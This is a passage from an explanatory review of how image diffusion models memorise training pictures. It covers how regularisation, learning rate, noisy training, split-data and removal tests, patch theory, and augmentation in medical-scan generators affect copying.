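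Part of the rise in FID is expected, because copying lowers FID when it is measured against the training set. But less copying can't explain the whole rise. With 1,000 pictures, a decay of 0.01 barely reduced copying, from 92.09% to 89.07%, yet FID rose from 7.99 to 13.47, so the pictures must have become worse for some other reason. At 0.05 the damage is probably much greater, and the simplest explanation is that strong decay stops the network from fitting anything well, including what the training pictures have in common.

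The most interesting setting is 0.01 with 2,000 pictures, which cut copying by about two fifths while FID rose only from 14.41 to 17.02. This could be a real gain, since some of that small rise may come from the loss of copies. We can't tell from the available scores, because they belong to the samples with the highest memorisation ratio during training, which aren't necessarily the samples with the best pictures. A score against unseen pictures would be more informative.

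*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a better measure of quality, the average log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the model. With 3,200 training samples, weak weight decay led to heavy copying and poor likelihood, while a suitable amount prevented copying and improved the likelihood. With 10,000 samples, copying was less likely anyway, and strong decay did harm. The summary of these results does not mention flips, crops, dropout or weight averaging. Moderate weight decay can therefore help when data are scarce, but the best strength depends on the size of the training set.

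Weight averaging made much less difference to copying. Gu and colleagues varied how slowly old weights fade from the average, from the usual rate of 0.99929 down to 0, which means no averaging. With 2,000 pictures, the ratio stayed between 57.80% and 61.38%. Averaging did improve the pictures, with an FID of 14.41 at the usual rate and 22.39 without averaging. Because copying barely changed, leaving averaging on in an experiment about copying is a small departure from an unregularised run.

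None of the experiments described here changes dropout alone and counts copies. Dropout isn't enough to prevent copying, because Favero and colleagues trained their models with 30% dropout and the ones with small training sets still ended up copying everything. It may have delayed the start of copying or slowed its spread, but testing that would require repeating those runs at 0%, 10% and 30% dropout.

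### Large learning rates

The learning rate decides how far the weights move at each update. It can also decide which solutions training is able to reach. Consider an error that depends on a single weight x and equals ½ h x², where h is the curvature. The best value is x = 0. Gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with

(1 − ηh) x

at each update. The weight approaches 0 only if ηh is below 2. With h = 100 and η = 0.015, each update multiplies x by −0.5 and the weight settles. With η = 0.03 each update multiplies it by −2, so it moves further away every time. A large learning rate therefore cannot settle at a sharply curved minimum, even if the error there is lowest.

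A large enough learning rate can keep a diffusion model from learning the ideal denoiser, according to Marion and Wu's summary of a 2025 result they obtained with two colleagues. At low noise, the ideal denoiser jumps from one training picture to another, and the corresponding minimum of the training loss is typically sharp. Training can't settle in that minimum when the learning rate is large enough, so the model learns a smoother function.

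The later sweep supports this only in part. Marion and Wu plotted training time multiplied by the learning rate, since an update with twice the learning rate should have about twice the effect. On this scale, copying began later at higher learning rates. But copying can begin later on this scale and still begin after fewer updates. For example, if the learning rate is four times higher and copying begins at twice the value on this scale, it begins after half as many updates. The delay therefore means that the start of copying did not speed up in proportion to the learning rate. It does not mean that the models copied less. The largest learning rate, 0.0004, was close to the point where training breaks down. Once copying was under way, the learning rate had little effect.

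The quality of the pictures generated before copying began did improve. The theory doesn't directly predict this, because it concerns the end of training and the improvement came earlier. Marion and Wu consider this an open question.

### Training on noisier pictures

In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) change how the model is trained. They start from the premise that the model determines a picture's content and layout while the noise is strong, and fills in the details while it is weak. A model that has memorised only the details might therefore still produce varied pictures.

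Their method trains the two ranges on different data:

1. Choose a noise strength σₙ that separates the ranges.
2. Before training, make one noisy version of each picture at strength σₙ and keep it fixed.
3. For noise weaker than σₙ, train in the usual way on the clean pictures.
4. For stronger noise, add further noise to the fixed noisy version, and judge the network by how well it recovers that version.

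The network still has to output an estimate of the clean picture, so the last step needs a correction. Let s be the fixed noisy version, x the noisier input at strength σ, and D the network's estimate of the clean picture. Where noise is simply added to the pixel values, the error becomes

|(1 − r) D + r x − s|², with r = σₙ² / σ².

A fraction r of the noise variance in x was already present in s, so the best guess for s lies that fraction of the way from the clean picture to x. With σₙ = 1 and σ = 2, r is 0.25, so the formula adds three quarters of the network's estimate to one quarter of the input.

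Using only one noisy version of each picture matters because, with fresh noise each time, the network could in effect average the noise away and recover the picture. The average of 10,000 versions with σₙ = 1 has an error of only about 0.01 per pixel value. The network can't recover the clean picture exactly from a single fixed version. Shah and colleagues argue that the noisy version is also harder to store than the clean one, because noise has no pattern that would let the network compress it.

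On 300 pictures from FFHQ, values of σₙ between 0.4 and 4 gave different balances of copying and FID. Some setting of the new method did at least as well as ordinary training on both measures and better on one of them. Values outside this range gave the same behaviour as ordinary training. Shah and colleagues also looked at single denoising steps. Given a very noisy input, an ordinary model trained on few pictures produced a sharp, overconfident estimate, while their model produced a blurred one, much like a model trained on far more data. In describing the method, they do not say whether they used flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

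With this method, a network that learned both noise ranges perfectly would still copy. At weak noise its best solution is the ideal denoiser for the clean pictures, so the last steps of generation would lead to one of those pictures regardless of the earlier steps. Shah and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a reasonably smooth network avoids this. Their method therefore also depends on the network falling short of the optimum at weak noise. Its advantage over strong weight decay is that it leaves the network free to fit fine detail and acts only at the noise levels where copying would fix the whole composition.

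### What "unregularised" can mean

"Unregularised" can only mean that the listed explicit measures (flips, crops, dropout, weight decay and weight averaging) are off, because other constraints remain. Training still ends at some point, the learning rate rules out some solutions, and the network has a limited size and a particular design.

The stopping time needs the most care, because a model that starts to copy later can look like one that never copies. Suppose one version of a model starts to copy after 300,000 updates and another after 600,000. At 250,000 updates neither copies, and at 450,000 only the first does. Results from 250,000 updates alone would suggest that the difference between the versions has no effect on copying, while results from 450,000 alone would suggest that the second version prevents it entirely. Experiments on augmentation face the same risk if flips delay copying.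 Comparing the amount of copying throughout training avoids this problem, provided that the runs continue until both versions have started to copy.

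## How can one show that a generator has learned more than its training pictures?

A generator can score zero on a copy test without having learned anything, since pure noise contains no copies either. Adding a quality score such as FID is not enough. A program that only stores 10,000 photographs of faces and returns one at random, mirrored left to right, could do well on both measures. A distance-ratio test against the originals would find few copies, and the FID would be excellent because a set of mirrored faces looks much like a set of unmirrored ones.

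A more direct approach is to change the training photographs and see whether the output changes. The mirroring program would return different faces if it stored different photographs, but a generator that has learned what faces look like in general should return much the same faces.

### Two networks, no photographs in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues built such a test in 2023 and published it in 2024. They shrank CelebA photographs to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and drew two sets with no photographs in common. They trained one network on each set, started both from the same picture of noise, and compared the results. They repeated this with sets of different sizes:

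| Faces in each set | What the two networks generated from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | different faces, each nearly identical to a training photograph |
| 1,000 | faces similar to a training photograph, but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | nearly the same face, unlike any photograph in either set |

The two networks had no training photographs in common, so they could not have produced matching faces by copying. With 100,000 training faces, the match must therefore come from properties the two sets share as collections of faces, together with the design of the network. The generated faces were also convincing, which a match alone does not guarantee, and the networks' denoising error was the same on training and unseen photographs.

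Every network trained for 1,000 epochs, so the larger sets did not reduce copying by repeating each picture fewer times. The networks did not always agree. In one case, two trained on 100,000 faces started from the same noise but diverged about halfway through generation and produced different faces. The number of pictures needed also varies, and 20,000 per set were enough for a simpler network trained on photographs of bedrooms at 32 by 32 pixels.

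Kadkhodaie and colleagues follow the training procedure of an earlier paper on denoising, and do not themselves mention flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging. Flips would not spoil the test, because they would not put the same photograph in both sets. But they would add patterns to each set, so the networks might need fewer photographs before they start to agree.

The number of pictures needed for two models to agree also depends on when training stops. Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, when those trained on 1,000 faces were already producing distorted near-copies of them. Favero and colleagues later ran a version of the test throughout training, and 2,048 faces per model were enough for agreement until the models began copying and their outputs diverged.

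### Switching off one picture

The split-data test replaces the whole training set at once, so it cannot show how much a generated picture depends on one photograph or one artist. Measuring that by retraining would take a separate run for every photograph. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) avoid this retraining by building a generator from many component networks, each trained on a different selection of the data. The generator averages the components' estimates at every denoising step. To remove a picture's influence, they switch off every component trained on it and generate again from the same noise.

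This works only if switching off one picture does not remove others as well. With four components, there are six ways to choose two of them, so six pictures can each train a different pair. Removing the picture that trained components 1 and 2 leaves components 3 and 4, and each of the other five pictures trained at least one of those. With 22 components and 11 per picture, there are 705,432 possible choices, more than enough for the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, which would otherwise require 50,001 separately trained models.

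The 2024 experiments used these collections:

| Collection | Training pictures | Removed at a time | Flips | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256 to 8,192 | one picture | off | off |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 256 to 8,192 | one picture | on | off |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 500 and 50,000 | one picture | on | 10% |
| CelebA | 15,363 to 162,770 | one person | off | off |
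| MetFaces (faces in artworks) | 1,336 | one of 744 artists | on | off |
| ArtBench, landscapes only | 6,414 | one of 946 artists | on | off |
| ArtBench (artworks) | 50,000 | one of 2,108 artists | on | 10% |

Dai and Gifford trained with their optimiser's default settings, which include no weight decay, and they don't mention random crops or weight averaging. Flips cause no ambiguity in this test because a picture and its mirror image belong to the same source, so switching off that source removes both.

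For each generated picture, they measured the counterfactual radius, the largest change that any single removal caused. The radius shrank as the training set grew. From this trend, they estimate that with 100 million training pictures it would be about 7, measured as pixel distance at 256 by 256 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 0.016 per value, slightly less than the change from saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG.

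The two researchers named this fall in influence "attribution decay" and published the work in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's announcement, *When AI art has no author* (2026), they trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and more than 160,000 pictures. The radius followed an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of pictures divided it by the same factor. They also trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same data, and both kinds of generator made pictures of about the same quality by standard measures. Dai says that the composite generators do very poorly with little data but improve faster than ordinary ones as the data grow. The announcement does not mention augmentation or regularisation.

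The decay also appeared in a small-scale version where the researchers retrained the model, 1,282 times in all, instead of switching components off, which suggests that the switching off does not cause it. It appeared again when they removed the same fraction of the data at every set size, so it is not just a result of one picture being a smaller part of a larger set. For another check in the 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford used sets of 384 pictures. For each of 1,024 outputs, they listed the eight training pictures that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists overlapped in 272 cases with components switched off and in 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance.

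### What a small influence can hide

Like counterfactual memorisation, the removal test avoids the blue-sky problem. Dai and Gifford found similar cases among handwritten digits. With 8,192 training pictures, some generated digits very closely matched a training picture, but removing that picture made no visible difference to those digits.

Duplicates cause the opposite error. If a photograph is in the training set a hundred times under different names, a model may reproduce it exactly, but removing any one copy would change almost nothing, so the output would count as unattributable although it is a copy. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, a column in *The Art Newspaper*, Yavuz (2026) raises this problem using David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* as an example. Dai answers that a model trained without any of Hockney's work could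 still produce something like the painting if the data contained enough traces of it, such as parodies.

A small radius shows only that no single source was necessary. Gifford goes further than the test allows when he describes the models as "creating brand new outputs", because showing that an output is new still requires a search for copies. The sources could also still be necessary together. As Dai points out, removing every artwork would leave no model at all. Yavuz adds that even if a company could show that an output was unattributable, it might still be liable for how it trained the model.

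The number of pictures per source matters too. Yavuz reproduces a picture made by a model trained on the work of 744 artists. The 2024 version of that collection averages fewer than two pictures per artist, so removing an artist removes very little. The full ArtBench set averages about 24. An artist with thousands of widely copied works is a harder case.

The method has two weaknesses. Switching off half the components also changes the relative influence of the remaining pictures, since some trained most of the components still in use and others only a few. A large radius may therefore overstate the influence of the removed picture, and a small radius is the more reliable finding. The composite generator may also copy less than an ordinary one, because each picture was used to train only half of its components, and the estimates from the other half pull the average away from that picture.

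For the larger pictures, the 2024 experiments also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures before the diffusion model trains on them. Most used the one from Stable Diffusion, which may have been trained on some of the same pictures. Switching off components does not remove any effect of that overlap. To avoid this, Dai and Gifford trained their own autoencoder on separate CelebA photographs, and they ran the face experiments with both autoencoders.

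James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes in MIT's announcement that attribution will probably fail for interesting models and that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

### Recombining patches

These tests can show that a model has generalised, but not how it produces something new. Kamb and Ganguli propose an explanation in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), published in 2025. They start from two properties of convolutional networks, which build pictures by applying the same small filters everywhere. The first is locality, which means that the network computes each pixel from a limited area around it. The second is equivariance, which means that the network applies the same rule at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers had long regarded both as mere technical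 limitations that stopped diffusion models from making perfect replicas.

The ideal denoiser compares a noisy picture with whole training pictures. A denoiser with these two limitations can only compare small windows. Its best estimate of the pixel at the centre of a window is

output = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), with wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²).

The sum runs over every window at every position in every training picture. Here cⱼ is the value at the centre of window j, and dⱼ is the distance between window j and the noisy window. Different parts of the output can therefore come from different training pictures, or from different places in one picture.

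For example, suppose the only training picture is a ring of six pixels, 000111, where 0 is black, 1 is white and the last pixel is next to the first.

| Denoiser | Rings it can generate |
|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | 1, the training ring |
| Ideal denoiser, with every shifted version added to the training set | 6, the training ring and its shifts |
| Best denoiser with the same rule everywhere, comparing whole rings | the same 6 |
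| Best denoiser with the same rule everywhere, comparing windows of three pixels | 20 |

The last denoiser can generate any ring in which every group of three neighbouring pixels also occurs in the training ring. For example, it can generate 001111, which is not a shifted version of the training ring 000111, but it cannot generate 010000, because 010 does not occur in the training ring.

The two middle rows give the same result. Using one rule at every position has the same effect as training on every shifted version of the picture, so a convolutional network has something like shift augmentation built into its design, which remains when researchers switch augmentation off. This suggests that random crops, which mostly shift the picture, add less to such a network than one might expect. Flips are different, because a mirrored window is not in the list unless it also occurs in the training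 pictures.

In practice the match is only approximate. Pictures have edges, which a network can use to tell positions apart, and many networks use attention, a mechanism that links distant parts of a picture. Kamb and Ganguli's formula closely predicts the output of networks without attention when they are trained on small collections. Networks with attention produce more coherent pictures, but some of their mistakes still fit the theory. For example, one produced a recognisable dog with three eyes, whose positions matched features in the formula's output. Kamb and Ganguli's summary of these comparisons does not mention flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

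The design of the networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained may favour local solutions, but it does not enforce them. When they trained on 100 bedroom photographs, the output consisted of patches from different training photographs. When they rearranged the pixels of 100,000 face photographs, using the same rearrangement for each, the network denoised them much worse, although an ideal denoiser would do equally well on both versions. The network therefore depends on neighbouring pixels being related. But in their main face network, each output pixel could depend on an area of 92 by 92 pixels, which is larger than the whole photograph, and that network copied whole faces when the training set was small.

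Google Research's *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* offers a rival explanation. It attributes novelty to smoothing, as in the earlier one-pixel example, where a straight line ran through the staircase. Both explanations may be right, since a network could smooth over windows as well as over whole pictures.

The patch theory shows that any yes-or-no count of copies can miss copied pieces. A picture made entirely of pieces from a dozen training photographs may differ enough from each of them to count as new.

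### Closer to the training set than chance

A model's outputs can also become more like its training pictures without copying any of them. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 models, each on a different set of 1,024 greyscale faces. They used no augmentation and do not mention dropout, weight decay or weight averaging. They generated faces from the same noise with each model and compared the outputs of all 105 pairs of models. On average, the paired outputs were most alike after about 620 epochs. The denoising error on unseen faces kept falling until about epoch 1,333, but by then some pairs produced visibly different faces, each with features close to those of the nearest photographs in its own model's training set.

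The distance-ratio test found copies in fewer than 0.1% of outputs at every stage. A researcher who relied on the copy count and the error on unseen faces would have seen nothing wrong and might have chosen epoch 1,333 as the best point to stop training.

To judge whether generated pictures are too close to the training set, one must know how close new pictures from the same source would normally be. Nobody can calculate that for faces, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues also used artificial sequences of 16 symbols from a known grammar. They compared how close generated sequences and fresh sequences from the grammar were to the training set. With 12,000 training sequences, the generated ones became unusually close to the training set while the error on unseen sequences was still falling. This phase was longer with 5,000 training sequences and negligible with 70,000.

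The researchers' explanation is that a network first learns simple patterns, which it has enough examples to learn correctly. It has too few examples for finer patterns, so it learns an approximation that depends on the particular ones it has seen. A rough approximation is still better than none, so the error on unseen data falls while the dependence on training examples grows. The researchers found the same effect without a neural network, using a generator that picks a training sequence and changes each symbol with a fixed probability. The setting with the lowest error on unseen sequences already produced sequences that were too close to the training set.

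### Memorised structure without whole copies

*Beyond Sample Copying* measures the same kind of dependence inside the denoiser, by comparing its errors on training and unseen pictures at each noise strength:

relative gap = (error on unseen pictures − error on training pictures) / error on training pictures.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gap widened with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets. It was widest at intermediate noise, where the picture is only partly visible, so having stored it helps most. The paper uses the training settings of Karras and colleagues unless it states otherwise, and does not separately list flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

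To explain the gap, the paper uses a deliberately imperfect denoiser, one that would be ideal if random noise of strength δ were added to the training pictures. When δ is zero, the denoiser copies training pictures. Otherwise it generates them with random deviations, which shrink as δ falls, much as they might during training.

This model also shows why a yes-or-no count can be misleading. Suppose each output deviates randomly from a training picture by a distance s, and the next training picture is a distance D from that one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the deviation is almost perpendicular to the line between the two training pictures, so the distance-ratio test compares s with √(D² + s²). The ratio falls below 1/3 only when s is less than about 0.35 D. Reducing s from D to 0.4 D brings the outputs much closer to the training pictures, but the count stays at practically zero.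 Reducing s from 0.36 D to 0.34 D hardly changes the pictures, but the count jumps to nearly 100%.

The paper also tests for this dependence while a model generates. At each step, it measures the average similarity between the model's current estimate of the finished picture and the 20 nearest training pictures, then does the same for the 20 nearest unseen pictures, using the features of a separate image-recognition network. On ImageNet, the estimates were more similar to the training pictures. This difference grew with longer training and larger models, while similarity to unseen pictures did not fall. The models were therefore depending more on their training set as their pictures became more realistic. It is not yet known whether stronger dependence leads to more copies or makes private pictures easier to recover.

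## How much does augmentation reduce copying when nothing else changes?

The most direct evidence comes from generators trained on medical scans. Collections of one kind of scan are often small, so these generators copy often enough for researchers to measure the effect of augmentation. Each copy can also expose a patient's data.

Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, trained a latent diffusion model on 242 small three-dimensional CT scans of deposits in heart arteries. This type of model works on images that an autoencoder has compressed. They generated 1,000 scans, found the one closest to each training scan, and had two people decide together whether it was a copy. The model copied 59% of the training scans when trained without augmentation and 41% when trained with it. The paper does not name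 the augmentations or mention dropout, weight decay or weight averaging. The difference is about 44 scans, but the paper reports no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the result varies by chance.

### Four collections of scans

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They used two latent diffusion models, MedDiff and MONAI, and a two-dimensional version of MONAI for X-rays. With augmentation on, each scan had a 50% chance of being flipped and a 50% chance of being rotated by up to 5 degrees. The three-dimensional models trained for about 150,000 updates and the X-ray model for 200,000. The paper does not mention random crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

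From each model, they generated as many scans as there were in the training set. The table gives the results without augmentation and then with it:

| Collection | Training scans | Model | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries, CT | 242 | MedDiff | 43.8% → 40.1% | 91.7% → 72.7% |
| Heart arteries, CT | 242 | MONAI | 40.5% → 36.0% | 83.1% → 76.3% |
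| Knees, MRI | 904 | MedDiff | 40.2% → 27.7% | 76.1% → 36.0% |
| Knees, MRI | 904 | MONAI | 48.3% → 27.1% | 87.4% → 61.5% |
| Brains, MRI | 1,000 | MedDiff | 24.8% → 8.7% | 37.3% → 9.3% |
| Brains, MRI | 1,000 | MONAI | 30.8% → 6.3% | 51.0% → 6.4% |
| Chests, X-ray | 10,000 | MONAI (2D) | 32.6% → 5.6% | 54.5% → 7.3% |

Copying fell with augmentation in all seven comparisons, but the relative fall in the share of training scans copied ranged from 8% to 83%. The share of the output made up of copies can also fall by more than the number of training scans copied. With MedDiff on the heart scans, copies fell from 91.7% to 72.7% of the output, but they still exposed 97 training scans, down from 106.

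The 2023 study found a much larger fall in copying on the same heart scans, 18 percentage points compared with about 4. It generated four times as many scans, relied on human judgement rather than an automatic test, and may have used different augmentations. The effect on this collection is therefore uncertain.

Part of the reduction came from worse images. The researchers think the sharp fall for brain scans may be due to unrealistic output, because these scans have only 16 slices and augmentation distorted them. MedDiff's knee scans were also very poor when it was trained with augmentation. MONAI's knee scans were slightly blurred with or without augmentation but otherwise kept their quality, so their fall in copying from 48.3% to 27.1% is the most convincing of the large reductions.

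### Does the copy test recognise altered copies?

A test that misses mirrored copies would exaggerate how much flips reduce copying. Dar and colleagues tried to avoid this with contrastive learning. They trained a network to turn each scan into a short list of numbers, so that a scan and its altered versions got similar lists and different scans got dissimilar ones. The alterations included flips, rotations and slight changes in contrast.

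They then compared each training scan with the generated scan whose list was most similar, and counted the training scan as copied if the similarity exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 5% of training scans exceeded it when compared with real scans the generator had never seen.

The test found flipped and rotated copies in the output of the augmented models. For MONAI, it detected between 80.6% and 100% of the copies that a person identified among 100 pairs per collection. The paper does not give a separate detection rate for altered copies, so the test may still miss them more often than unaltered ones.

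However, the test's failure to recognise altered copies cannot explain the largest reductions. If flips and rotations were applied independently, a quarter of the scans seen in training were unaltered. If the model also reproduced each version as often as it had seen it, a test that missed every altered copy should still find about a quarter of the copies, so the measured share of copies in the output should fall by about three quarters. For MONAI's brain scans and X-rays, it fell by 87%.

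The test can also overcount copies by raising false alarms. When the researchers compared generated X-rays with real ones that the model had not trained on, the test still counted 5.9% of the real ones as copied. The figure for the augmented model was about the same, at 5.6%, so we can't tell from the count whether that model copied anything. However, the researchers show X-rays from this model that closely resemble training pictures, with small changes such as a missing wire or a blurred letter.

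A rough correction is possible. If the test detects a share s of real copies and wrongly flags a share f of new pictures, then

corrected share = (measured share − f) / (s − f).

With the error rates from the 100 labelled pairs, the MONAI results become:

| Collection | s | f | Corrected share copied, no augmentation | Corrected share copied, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries | 88.4% | 5.3% | 42% | 37% |
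| Knees | 100% | 14.5% | 40% | 15% |
| Brains | 80.6% | 5.7% | 34% | 1% |
| Chests | 83.3% | 5.8% | 35% | 0% |

These figures are approximate because 100 pairs give only rough error rates and the correction assumes that those rates also apply to the augmented models. Still, they suggest that false alarms made augmentation look less effective than it was.

### Comparison with doubling the data

In theory, flips should reduce copying no more than doubling the training set would, given the same number of updates. We can check this roughly with the brain scans, because Dar and colleagues also trained MONAI on larger sets for the same 150,000 updates. Doubling the set from 1,000 to 2,000 scans reduced the share of training scans copied from 28.4% to 8.6%, and the share of generated scans that were copies from 47.6% to 16.4%. Augmenting the 1,000 scans instead reduced these shares to 6.3% and 6.4%.

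Augmentation therefore reduced copying slightly more than doubling the data did. This is consistent with the limit for flips, because the rotations added more versions of each scan and the pictures also became worse. Separating these effects would take one run with flips only and another with rotations only.

### Fewer pictures stored, altered copies or later copying?

A copy count may be lower because the model stored fewer training pictures, stored as many but in altered form, or started copying later.

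A search for altered copies has to cover every altered version of each training picture, which the contrastive test does approximately. Zeng and colleagues saw such copies directly when they trained an ordinary diffusion model on photographs of flowers with flip augmentation. With 100 or 500 training pictures, the model often generated training photographs or their mirror images, and with 2,749 it generated new flowers. They do not mention random crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging for these runs.

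This experiment shows that flips do not prevent copying, but it had no run without flips, so it cannot show how much they reduce it. It also does not isolate the effect of training-set size, because the models trained on smaller sets saw each picture more often. All three models received 43,000 updates of 64 pictures each, or about 27,500 epochs for the smallest set and 1,000 for the largest.

To tell whether augmentation delays copying, one has to count copies throughout training, with and without augmentation, until both models copy. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes counts made throughout training but does not compare augmentation settings. Dar and colleagues tracked copying over time only in models trained without augmentation, where it kept rising as training continued.

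In the X-ray experiment, augmentation may only have delayed copying, and the augmented model might have caught up with longer training. Without augmentation, a model trained on 10,000 X-rays had copied 11.2% of them after 100,000 updates and about 33% after 200,000. If augmentation had halved the speed at which copying develops, the augmented model would have copied 11.2% after 200,000 updates. It copied 5.6%, so a delay of somewhat more than a factor of two could account for the whole reduction. A delay of that size is plausible because augmentation enlarges the training set, and models trained on larger sets start copying later.

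If the difference remained after copying had levelled off in both models, and the test recognised altered copies, the augmented model would have stored fewer pictures in a form it can reproduce. Researchers can also test for storage directly, without waiting for the model to generate a copy. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) do this in *SolidMark* by adding a border in a random shade of grey to each training picture. After training, they give the model the picture without its border and have it fill in the border. The shade is unrelated to the picture, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have stored the link between the two.

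If flips were on during training, querying with both the original picture and its mirror image would show whether the model had stored either version. Kriplani and colleagues altered the queries but not the training pictures. They further trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 pictures with borders, and the model predicted 68 shades to within 0.005. It predicted 47 when they turned the queries upside down, and between 48 and 58 when they randomly cropped them. In their main account, the researchers do not say whether flips, random crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging were on during training.

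The numbers are close to chance, so the drop is weak evidence that the model had stored exact pixels. If the shades were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the researchers queried all 5,000 pictures, guessing would get about 50 of them right. The method would need a stronger signal to establish what augmentation does. Membership tests could also help, since they may detect pictures that a model has stored but does not generate. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* applies them at two stages of training without flips.

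### Augmenting only the pictures at risk

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, concentrate augmentation on pictures that the model seems about to memorise. They add it to a method that already includes two other measures against copying. The method trains separate networks on parts of the data and regularly averages their weights, and it skips any picture whose denoising error is unusually low. They augment pictures whose error is just above the skipping limit, more strongly the closer the error is to that limit.

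On CIFAR-10, adding this augmentation reduced the number of copies among 65,536 generated pictures from 117 to 81, where a picture counted as a copy if it passed a test equivalent to a calibrated distance below 1. FID worsened from 8.34 to 9.20. Because the test compares pixels with the original training pictures, it may have missed some altered copies, which would exaggerate the reduction.

They also continued training Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned pictures and used SSCD features to measure how similar its outputs were to the training pictures. With augmentation, the threshold score for the most similar 5% of outputs fell from 0.393 to 0.350, while FID changed only from 16.9 to 16.7. They do not mention using ordinary flips, random crops, dropout or weight decay in training, and the only weight averaging they describe is the regular averaging of the separate networks. Both results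 show the effect of adding augmentation to two other measures, and augmentation alone may have a different effect.

### Alterations that did not help

Guan and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the training pictures, without their other measures. The number of copies rose from 465 to 593 on CIFAR-10 and from 19,053 to 19,295 on a collection of dog photographs, but fell from 1,727 to 1,037 on CIFAR-100. The generated pictures became much worse in all three cases (on CIFAR-10, FID went from 8.81 to 94.61), so these counts are little evidence of how noise would affect copying in a model that still made good pictures.

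Zeng and colleagues tested augmentation on HyperDiffusion, which generates the weights of small neural networks that each describe a three-dimensional shape. They added versions of each network with the neurons reordered, which leaves the shape unchanged. When they added just one version of each network and trained for twice as many epochs, HyperDiffusion no longer produced meaningful shapes. With three or more added versions, training did not converge.

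Adding noise to the training weights did not reduce copying either. HyperDiffusion's outputs moved closer to the training networks, with the average distance falling from 7.03 to 3.24. Another generator, G.pt, includes reordering in its standard training, but its outputs still closely matched reordered training networks. The paper does not mention weight decay or weight averaging for these generators, and it tests added dropout separately.

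These results show that an alteration can preserve everything that matters to people and still make the data too hard to model. They do not predict what flips do to pictures. A mirrored photograph has the same textures and many of the same shapes as the original, whereas a reordered list of weights may have little in common with the original that a network can easily learn.

### When augmentation leaks into the output

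Leakage means that a generator learns to produce altered pictures, such as rotated faces or pictures with their edges cut off. An ideal denoiser would do this because it treats every altered picture as a training picture. Leakage can also make a count of copies too low, because a shifted copy with a blank edge may be counted as a new picture.

In *Score Augmentation for Diffusion Models*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that FID on CIFAR-10 worsened from 4.05 to 11.02 when they shifted training pictures and blanked out random rectangles without giving the network any information about these changes.

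Adversarial generators have a remedy of their own. They consist of a generator and a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. In the 2020 method behind StyleGAN-ADA, Karras and colleagues alter both the real and the generated pictures before the discriminator sees them. Suppose that none of the real pictures is mirrored, that the program mirrors each picture with probability p, and that the generator itself produces a share q of mirrored pictures. The discriminator then sees these shares of mirrored pictures:

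- real: p
- generated: q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

The two are equal only if q(1 − 2p) = 0, so unless p is one half, the generator must produce no mirrored pictures to match the real ones. If p is one half, any q matches and the flips can leak into the generated pictures. The method is adaptive because the program raises p when the discriminator overfits and lowers it when it does not.

This does not work for diffusion models, which learn directly from the altered pictures. If a tenth of the training pictures are rotated, the ideal denoiser will generate rotated pictures about a tenth of the time. The 2022 design of Karras and colleagues therefore tells the network which alteration it is seeing:

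1. Alter the clean picture, for example by rotating it.
2. Add noise, and give the network both the noisy picture and the settings of the alteration, such as the angle.
3. Train the network to recover the altered clean picture.
4. When generating, set all the settings to zero, which stands for an unaltered picture.

The settings work like the labels that increased copying in Gu and colleagues' experiments, because they restrict the ideal denoiser's average to pictures with the same settings. With all settings at zero, that average includes only the original training pictures, so the ideal denoiser generates the same pictures as it would without augmentation. Any reduction in copying must therefore come from how a real network learns, for example because it trains on each unaltered picture less often or uses the same weights for all settings.

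SDXL, a 2023 successor to Stable Diffusion, uses the same idea for crops. Its network receives the position of each crop during training, and the user can set this position to zero to get a picture with the subject in full view.

### What Score Augmentation adds

Hou and colleagues alter the picture after adding noise, so the noise is shifted or blanked out too. They train the network to recover the clean picture with the same alteration. A shifted noisy picture then has a blank strip along one edge. Generation starts from noise that fills the whole frame, so the network can use the absence of a strip as a cue to produce an unshifted picture, even without receiving the augmentation settings.

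This fails for rotations by 90 degrees, because rotated noise looks like any other noise. On CIFAR-10, the method reached an FID of 2.53 with shifts and blanked rectangles, without the augmentation settings as an input. Adding rotations worsened FID to 22.90, and including the settings as an extra input improved it to 2.21.

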